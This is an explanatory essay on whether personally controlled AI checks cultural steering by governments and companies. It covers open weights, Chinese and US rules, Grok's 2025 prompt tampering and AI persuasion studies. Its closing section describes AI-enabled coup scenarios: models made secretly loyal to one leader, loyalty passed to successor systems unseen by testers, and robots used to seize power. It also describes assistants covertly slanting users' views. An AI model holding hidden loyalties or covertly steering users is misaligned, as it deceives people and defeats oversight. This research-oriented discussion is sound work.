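# Decentralised personal AI as a check on government and corporate cultural steering

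## Who controls an AI model, and what makes one personal

Decentralised personal AI is AI that individuals control themselves, in the strongest case by running it on a computer they own. Most people instead use a chatbot that a company runs on its own machines, and the company decides which answers the chatbot gives, which requests it refuses and how long it stays available. A few companies hold most of this market. Hrant Kostanyan's *Open-weight AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) cites an estimate that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of language models through paid interfaces.

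Some people worry that a government or company that controls the assistants a population relies on could use them to shift what that population believes, or to rule it without needing its cooperation. Advocates of personal AI argue that widespread private ownership would make this harder. Critics answer that it would also help people who want to do harm, and would make dangerous systems impossible to correct. Judging either claim requires knowing who can change an AI model's behaviour, and at what stage of its development or use.

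### From training to daily use

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. An algorithm sets the weights during training, adjusting them to reduce the model's errors as it processes examples. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. The processing power needed to train or run a model is called compute.

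The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, divides a model's life into stages, from collecting data to updating the finished product. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, is easy to follow through these stages because its makers published nearly everything they did.

The trainer is the first to shape a model, by choosing its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. Its developers left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older copies of the web. They designed these filters to satisfy the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act, so legislators also influenced what the model was trained on.

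This first and largest stage, pre-training, gives a model broad knowledge but no settled way of responding. Its manner, values and refusals come from post-training, which the Apertus team began with about 4.2 million examples of good responses. The team then collected prompts and used another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to pick out those on which people's answers depend on their ideology. With some additions from other collections, this produced 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 uncontroversial ones. An off-the-shelf scoring model graded answers to the uncontroversial prompts. A language model graded answers to the controversial ones against the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the team drew up from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Further training then adjusted the model's weights to favour answers with high grades.

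The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and among respondents who took a side, agreement with its articles averaged 97.3%. This is only partly reassuring, because hardly anyone would oppose articles with titles like "Respectful Communication" and "Preventing Harm", and the team asked about the principles rather than the answers that result from them. Even sorting the prompts required judgement. Volunteers who labelled a sample for controversy were unanimous on only 52% of the items. In post-training, the trainer has to decide which questions are open and what a fair answer to them looks like.

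A host then turns the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. The host also writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The host may be the company that made the model or a different one. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, ranks three parties: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Operators may adjust Claude within limits set by Anthropic, and users may adjust it within limits set by operators. If an airline instructs Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should generally comply even without being given a reason, and the passenger may have no way to see the instruction. Operators cannot remove certain protections for users, but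 Anthropic decides what those protections are.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar "chain of command". Hard rules bind everyone outside the company. Developers and users can change the defaults, which cover things like tone, depth and even point of view. The user of a closed service can therefore influence how it behaves, but only where the company and the developer have left the choice open.

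The maker can also change or end the arrangement later. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* recounts that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in mid-2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working.

Governments can use law to influence every stage. *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of Anthropic's constitution, acknowledges that regulation can influence the company's decisions about Claude. Regulation can also apply to makers of downloadable models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which deal largely with content control, apply to both open and closed models.

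### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service, so the maker can monitor, change or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, though its training data and methods may stay secret. In the World Economic Forum article, Kostanyan compares the difference to that between renting and owning. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that signed a July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights. The comparison is fair for running a model but weaker for understanding it, since someone who owns a set of weights often has little idea of what produced them.

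Open-source AI closes some of that gap. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The maker must release the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The raw data may stay private, a compromise that some free-software advocates reject, according to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*. Apertus meets a stricter standard than most because its developers also publish the training code, intermediate versions and scripts to rebuild its data.

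Companies use these labels loosely. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) tried to standardise them with four tiers, from "open source AI with open data" down to "weights available AI", where the maker publishes the weights but restricts their use. Meta's Llama models fit the lowest tier. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, their licence forbids using them to train competing models and limits commercial use above certain user numbers. Such restrictions matter a good deal legally but less to the question of control, because a licence cannot physically stop someone who has the file from breaking its terms. Meta's licence also prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military projects used the models.

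A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, regardless of who controls it. An unchanged model stops being one once enough better models are released. The leading frontier models are closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months.

Once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because weights are a file and each download is a complete copy that works without any contact with the maker. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a motivated person can still get it from someone who kept or reposted a copy. The maker of an open-weight model also can't repair a flaw for every user at once, as the maker of a closed model can. It can only publish a repaired version and hope that people switch.

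Partial release may not hold either. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week they had leaked onto a file-sharing network. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) call this outcome predictable in *Democratising AI*. Supporters and critics of open weights both base their arguments on the fact that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Supporters value this because no government can quietly take the model away from its users, while critics object that nobody can take it away from criminals either.

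### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Seger and colleagues found that AI companies used the term "democratising AI" for at least four aims: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and public say over how AI is governed. These aims can conflict. For example, a public with a say over governance might vote to restrict access to some models, which would be democratic but not decentralised.

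"Decentralised" is also ambiguous. It can mean that many people can use AI, run it, adapt it or train it. Using a model requires only an account. Running one means having its weights on hardware one controls. Adapting a model means changing its behaviour beyond what a prompt can do, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. For a modest model, this can take a few hours on one high-end graphics chip. Training means creating the weights in the first place, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

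Four common arrangements show how far apart these can be. The table gives the party that is able to do each thing.

| Arrangement | Use | Run | Adapt | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription chatbot | Anyone the maker accepts | The maker | The maker; users within its limits | The maker |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Anyone the renter lets in | The renter, while the server's owner allows it | The renter | The maker |
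| Open-weight model on a laptop | The laptop's owner | The laptop's owner | The laptop's owner, within the machine's limits | The maker |
| Apertus, from a public consortium | Anyone | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | The consortium; others who can pay for the compute |

The owner of a rented server can shut a customer out, but a customer who has kept a copy of the weights can run the same model with another provider, which no subscriber to a closed chatbot can do. Running the model on a laptop removes the need for a provider, and this is already possible. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that runs at useful speed on a MacBook Pro.

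Someone who runs a model at home still depends on whoever could afford to train it. A public consortium changes who trains the model, but it still doesn't include everyone. The nearest thing to mass participation in training is probably BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year with French government funding. Even they needed a company, Hugging Face, to coordinate them.

Many parties can, however, adapt a model without downloading it. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that the law should require AI developers to give outside firms deep fine-tuning access, so that these firms could compete to fit closed models to different users' interests. Only the developer would still be able to run the model.

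### What makes an AI personal

Writers on personal AI define it differently. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, the public-policy scholar Ahn (2026) describes an architecture in which companies continue to train the core model centrally, while the user's own device adapts it to that person with data that never leaves the device. *Why create personal AI?*, an essay on the website of the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, defines it by loyalty, as an AI "truly on your side", and does not specify whose computer it runs on. Damien Henry's *The Personal AI Manifesto* calls for an AI with no conflict of interest and local models as a failsafe, and also for users to own their data and pick their sources. The Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* accepts that central models may be unavoidable but objects to combining them with central storage of people's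 memories and personal context, because that locks users in.

The argument about tyranny and steering requires separating personal AI from user alignment. Personal AI is an assistant that its user controls, meaning that the user has the power to change it. In its strongest form, it runs on the user's own hardware. User alignment means making an AI serve its user's aims in practice, instead of its maker's or a government's.

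A hosted assistant can be well aligned with its user. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising ChatGPT's responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If the company keeps to that, its customers get an assistant that works for them, although they control very little of it and have no power over the company's next decision. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) notes that the developer chose every feature a user meets and may revise it, so aligning the AI's behaviour today is different from aligning the developer's choices.

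Users also would not always notice a change. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping assistant whose host has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers. The customer gets the right item within budget and has no obvious reason to complain, even though the assistant passed over a cheaper one.

Running the assistant on the customer's laptop would remove the host's secret instruction, but it would not guarantee an honest assistant. The model's maker could have trained the same preference into the weights, possibly along with other slants it never disclosed, and there would be no instruction to find. The owner could retrain the model, but that helps only if they know something is wrong and have the skill to fix it. A model small enough for a laptop may also be worse at the job, so an assistant that serves only its owner's interests could still be less useful to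 them than a hosted one that also serves the host's.

The main question is whether AI that individuals control would stop a government or a company from steering what a society believes, or from ruling it without consent. Another is whether that protection would outweigh the harm other people could do with the same models.

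## What cultural steering is, how AI can do it, and how strongly

Cultural steering is the deliberate use of control over AI systems to shift what a population believes, values or considers acceptable to say. Control means power over systems that people use for their own purposes, whether through training, instructions or laws that bind the maker. The steerer has to intend the shift and aim it at a population, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot to deceive one pensioner isn't steering culture. Steering can be open, truthful, unsuccessful or well-intentioned. For example, a health ministry that made every assistant in the country recommend vaccination would be steering culture, though it might be justified in doing so.

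### Bias, moderation, censorship and advocacy

Steering is intentional, unlike the unintended bias that every model has to some degree. A model trained mostly on English web pages picks up their writers' assumptions without anyone planning it. Such biases can be hard to see. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models picked some activities too often when choosing between them. Where a model favoured the activities it preferred, its stated preferences typically explained the bias better than its ratings of what would benefit the user. The answers that users saw almost never mentioned any influence.

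A user therefore can't tell from an answer whether its slant is accidental or deliberate. Companies have a reason to fix accidental slants they learn about and to hide deliberate ones. A company may also discover an accidental slant that it likes and leave it alone. That probably counts as steering once the company keeps the slant for its effect on users, though an outsider would struggle to prove it.

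Content moderation blocks material to prevent a particular harm or to obey a law, as when a chatbot refuses to write a phishing email. It becomes steering when the moderator blocks material because of the opinions people might form from it. Censorship, the suppression of expression by an authority, overlaps with steering but is distinct from it. A government that forbids chatbots to discuss a massacre is doing both. But censorship existed for centuries before AI, and a company can steer people through an assistant that answers every question but always leans the same way.

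Open advocacy is easier to distinguish from steering. If a political party puts its name on a chatbot that argues for its policies, people know it is advocacy and can stop using it. The party would be steering if it secretly paid the maker of a general assistant to slip the same arguments to people who came for help with their taxes.

### Cases that strain the definition

An AI that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas isn't steering culture, because it withholds a dangerous skill without changing anyone's opinions. Refusing to discuss whether a certain government has used nerve gas probably is steering. Many refusals are harder to classify. A company may block jokes about religion only because it fears bad publicity, yet millions of users learn that such jokes are off limits. Because the definition depends on intention, this counts as a side effect, even if it changes what people treat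 as sayable as much as a deliberate campaign would. That is a real weakness, but defining steering by effect would be worse, because every widely used model has some effect on culture and all of them would count.

If a law requires AI models to be "neutral", someone has to decide what neutral means. People disagree even about which questions are controversial, as the volunteers who labelled prompts for Apertus did. Such a law comes close to cultural steering when lawmakers aim to remove one particular ideology and the law covers the systems the public uses. It is much further from steering if it applies one published test to every viewpoint and lets outsiders run the test.

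A national model trained to preserve a language meets the definition on its face, since its makers use their control over training to get people to value the language and keep using it. Few would object, because the model adds a choice and its purpose is public. Much the same is true of the Swiss AI Charter behind Apertus. Either would be more objectionable if the state made the model the only assistant allowed in schools, or quietly trained it on one official version of history. Calling something "steering" therefore doesn't imply that it is wrong. Advocates of personal AI worry about steering that people can't see or can't escape.

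### The means

The choice of training data has the deepest effect on a model. A model is unlikely to produce an argument that is rare in its training data, and if one side of a dispute appears there far more often, the model will tend to sound like that side. Only a trainer, or a government that can give trainers orders, can use this method, and redoing it is slow and expensive. If the trainer publishes the data, outsiders can search it for gaps. Otherwise they have to infer a slant from what the model writes. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for slant with about 2.5 million prompts, made by framing 212 political issues from real chatbot conversations in three ways each and combining them with 3,916 templates for writing requests. The responses can reveal that a model consistently leans one way on an issue, but not whether anyone intended it to.

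Post-training is cheaper and more exact, because the trainer can reward a chosen position on a few subjects and leave the rest alone. The maker and anyone else with the weights can do this. Outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions of the model's versions before and after a change, but they need the old version, which users can keep only if the model is open-weight.

Hidden instructions take even less effort. A host, or a business that builds on the host's model, can add a sentence to the system prompt in minutes and remove it just as fast. Users may notice a sudden change in behaviour or get the model to repeat its instructions, and some companies publish their prompts. But publication helps only if the published prompt is the one in use, and outsiders usually have to trust that it is.

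When an assistant searches the web before answering, the host also decides which sites it searches and how it ranks them. A slant introduced this way is hard to challenge because every statement in the answer can be accurate and linked to a source. Outsiders can follow the links and run the same search elsewhere, but to detect the slant they need to find the sources that the answer left out.

A model may refuse a question because its maker trained it to or because its host added a filter. Downloaded models keep the refusals that were trained in. Refusals are the easiest of these methods to notice, because anyone can ask several assistants the same question and see which decline. A vague or shortened answer has much the same effect and attracts less attention.

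Tailoring means fitting the message to the information the system has about the user. The host of an assistant with a long memory is best placed to do this because it has the personal data. Tailoring is hard to detect because each user sees only their own version. Outsiders would have to open many accounts with different invented personalities and compare the messages each one receives.

### China's rules on generated content

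Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires public AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. Organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

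A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a developer may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values, and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31. Providers are to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

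They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't comply by having its model refuse everything political. The model has to give answers that pass the content test, so the rules go beyond censorship and shape what people hear.

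The standard also covers models that run on people's own devices. Users must activate such a service through official channels, and the provider must include a module that checks output against keyword lists, keeps logs and fetches new lists when the device goes online. So an assistant is not personal just because it runs on its owner's hardware. But these duties apply to service providers, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get the module.

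The political parts of these rules clearly meet the definition of steering, because the state deliberately uses its legal power over AI makers to set what people's assistants may tell them about the state. Other parts, such as those on trade secrets and privacy, are unrelated to steering. Enforcement is less certain, and a note in the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expresses doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. The rules are evidence that the state has attempted to steer beliefs, but they don't show how far it has succeeded.

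### The American order on "woke AI"

The American case is less clear. In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which directs federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output, though exceptions are possible for national security systems. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), explains truth-seeking in terms of historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, which hardly anyone would object to. But the order's official text, published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of these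 ideologies.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December, told agencies how to carry this out. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, and contractors had to prepare for new contract clauses. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny and lets vendors evaluate themselves, which would leave companies largely to certify their own neutrality.

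As a purchasing rule, the order doesn't meet the definition of steering, because a government doesn't steer the public by choosing its own office software. But the order's opening lines justify it by the role AI will play in how "Americans of all ages" learn and get information, which goes well beyond office software. A company may also find it cheaper to sell everyone the model that satisfies a very large customer than to maintain two. If vendors changed their public models to keep federal contracts, and officials intended them to, the government would be steering the public through its purchasing power.

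Supporters can answer that the order only undoes steering by the companies, since it is directed at ideological agendas "built into" models. This is a fair reply where developers intended a slant, but the order replaces accidental slants with official influence.

### Grok in 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. For some hours afterwards, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. When one user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to. SpaceDaily notes that Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

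xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Whoever did it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised tighter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and posted Grok's system prompts publicly. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

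The person who made the May change used control over a public service to push one political message, which is steering or an attempt at it. Whether xAI was steering depends on who that person was and who else knew, and the evidence on both is mainly xAI's own account. Users noticed the change because Grok applied it even to questions about baseball. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked ordinary and the change might have lasted much longer.

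Events in July fit the definition less well. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, as saying that recent changes seemed to have encouraged toxic output and that language models don't precisely understand their prompts. Somebody chose the directive, but it is hard to believe they wanted this result.

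### How far a conversation moves people

None of these cases shows how much a steered assistant would change people's minds. Experiments give a better idea, though most test open persuasion. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5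 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so studies of leaflets and posts are a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots are.

The team then looked for what made a model persuasive. Ten times the training compute added about 1.6 points, but post-training could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Tailoring messages to each person added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. However, Hackenburg's team gave its models only a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, with some methods,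 nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with years of someone's conversations would know far more about them and might be more persuasive.

Packing the conversation with checkable claims worked best. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made models less accurate. With GPT-4o's March version, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under others. The errors don't seem to explain the added persuasion, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. If the quantity of claims matters more than their truth, fact-checking is a weak defence, since a government or company could probably get most of the effect from carefully selected true facts.

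Hackenburg and colleagues also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. At each turn the small model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to large companies. But hundreds of millions of people already use those companies' assistants every week, while someone with a persuasive model on a laptop still has to find people willing to talk to it.

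Lin and colleagues studied real elections in a December 2025 Nature paper. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland, which interviewed one of the researchers, puts the effect at about four times that of traditional advertising in the two previous elections. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that in Canada and Poland the chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points and about one in ten participants switched their stated vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

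The Nature study also found an unintended bias. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), one of two follow-ups that year, compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants'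 feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share of participants who signed a real petition with their name and email address by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone using AI to steer culture might therefore achieve a lot by getting people who already agree to act, without changing anyone's mind. These actions took little effort, however, so the results may not extend to more demanding ones, such as joining a strike.

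The effects fade. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In the study with the debaters, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

In most of these experiments the chatbot argued openly for one side. Another group of studies comes closer to steering, because participants thought they were just getting help.

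Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer, which influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A larger study, published in Science Advances in March 2026, used autocomplete suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the study had more than 2,500 participants, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the slant. On average, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions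 reasonable and balanced.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. In another task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Four in five began by asking for a basic explanation. People who know so little about a subject have little to check an answer against, and most people who ask an assistant a question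 are in the same position.

The sample was small and the researchers gave the chatbots heavy-handed instructions, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size. The neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the subjects that liberals tend to favour, which suggests that an assistant can shift people's views even without instructions to lean.

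Knowing that an AI may be biased or wrong does not always protect people from its influence. In Fisher's study, participants who noticed the bias were influenced no less, and in the autocomplete study a general warning that AI can make mistakes did not help. A more specific warning did have an effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they had first heard that it was politically biased. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus of academic economists, so this kind of warning can weaken a truthful assistant as well as a slanted one. A government could also use such warnings to make people distrust foreign or independent models.

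### From the laboratory to daily life

The effects are probably smaller outside experiments. Researchers paid participants to have a political conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the study with the debaters, and few people would choose to have one like it on their own. Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Researchers also instructed most of the models to persuade, whereas an assistant usually just answers a question. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tried to study this ordinary use by comparing people's views on policy before and after they talked with chatbots whose only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker.

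Other differences suggest larger effects. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the Nature study knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, whereas the user of a steered assistant would not. People also consult assistants repeatedly, which could renew effects that would otherwise fade. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of the shift survives a month, and that a new conversation each month adds another 10. The shift would settle at about 17 points after each conversation and about 7 just before the next. This generously assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, but even if later ones had much less effect, repetition would sustain a shift that mostly disappears after a single experiment.

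Rival campaigns push in opposite directions and partly cancel out, but a company whose assistant most people use has no such opponent on its own service and can lean the same way with everyone. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. The shift need not be large. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, remarked that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania can flip an election.

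Researchers know much less about slow cultural change. An experiment can measure someone's opinion of the death penalty before and after a chat, but it can't easily measure which questions people stop thinking of, what they assume their neighbours would find shocking, or which words come to seem normal. Those changes are closer to what "sayable" means. Researchers also can't raise half a country with a slanted assistant and use the other half as a control group.

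The nearest evidence is indirect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. Those were narrow judgements, not political convictions, but the finding suggests that repetition can build a habit as well as renew an opinion. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italians who talked with AI in four waves, though these cover only a short part of their lives. Older media have a longer record, and Fisher and colleagues cite substantial research in which slanted newspapers and broadcasters influenced people's political decisions. Readers of a partisan newspaper can at least argue about it with others who see the same front page, whereas normally only the user sees a conversation with an assistant.

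## How AI could make tyranny easier to establish and harder to end

A ruler who can't persuade people can still force them, but has always needed others to help. Soldiers have to fire, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to produce the wealth that pays for both, and any of them can refuse. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar joined crowds demanding the president's resignation and, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), told other units to refuse to shoot. The president fled. *Madagascar protests* (Taha, 2025) quotes a colonel from the same unit announcing that the army had taken power, so the soldiers' refusal removed a ruler without giving the country a democracy.

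AI-enabled tyranny is rule by a small group that uses AI so that it does not need the consent and cooperation of the people it rules. It would differ from older dictatorships mainly in that fewer people could stop it.

At present, even people who seize power by force need many others to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is already behind them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest don't know what their colleagues think. Governing afterwards is harder, and Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread.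 He argues that such a regime might use sufficiently capable AI to replace the people who would not cooperate.

### Three risk factors for a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors for coups using such AI.

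One route to tyranny is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably argue that military robots should obey presidential orders. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority if they conflict. In the civil service, AI could replace officials who would have refused an order or leaked it. Governments also lack the staff to use all their legal powers, a rarely noticed limit that cheap AI labour would remove. A leader could then investigate every opponent for every minor offence.

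A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular party's interests. The head of an AI company is best placed to create one. Doing so unnoticed would be hard today because many employees work on each model, but that protection disappears if AI systems take over the research. A secretly loyal model could then build the same loyalty into its successors, including those used in weapons.

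The last risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never offer the public their best tools for hacking or weapons design. A few executives or officials could give themselves access anyway. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is slow, but it could become an enormous advantage once AI speeds up AI research.

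The paper gives several scenarios for how these factors might combine. In one, the US government merges all frontier AI development into Project Prometheus in 2030 and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers find nothing because no other organisation has AI good enough to detect it. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White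 House and declares himself head of state, and the generals can't override the machines.

Reeves needs no human accomplice once he has replaced his staff, and he begins with lawful authority and a motive that many people would respect. The least convincing step is from controlling the laboratory to controlling the army. Davidson points out on AXRP that a real military would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, that contractors would review the designs, and that armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. It might be impossible to control all of these systems through one company's model.

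In another scenario, which doesn't involve robots, a head of state with sole access to the best AI wins elections with finely targeted messages, watches the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then has his AI carry out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature. Leaders have dismantled democracies in roughly this way without AI, and Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case.

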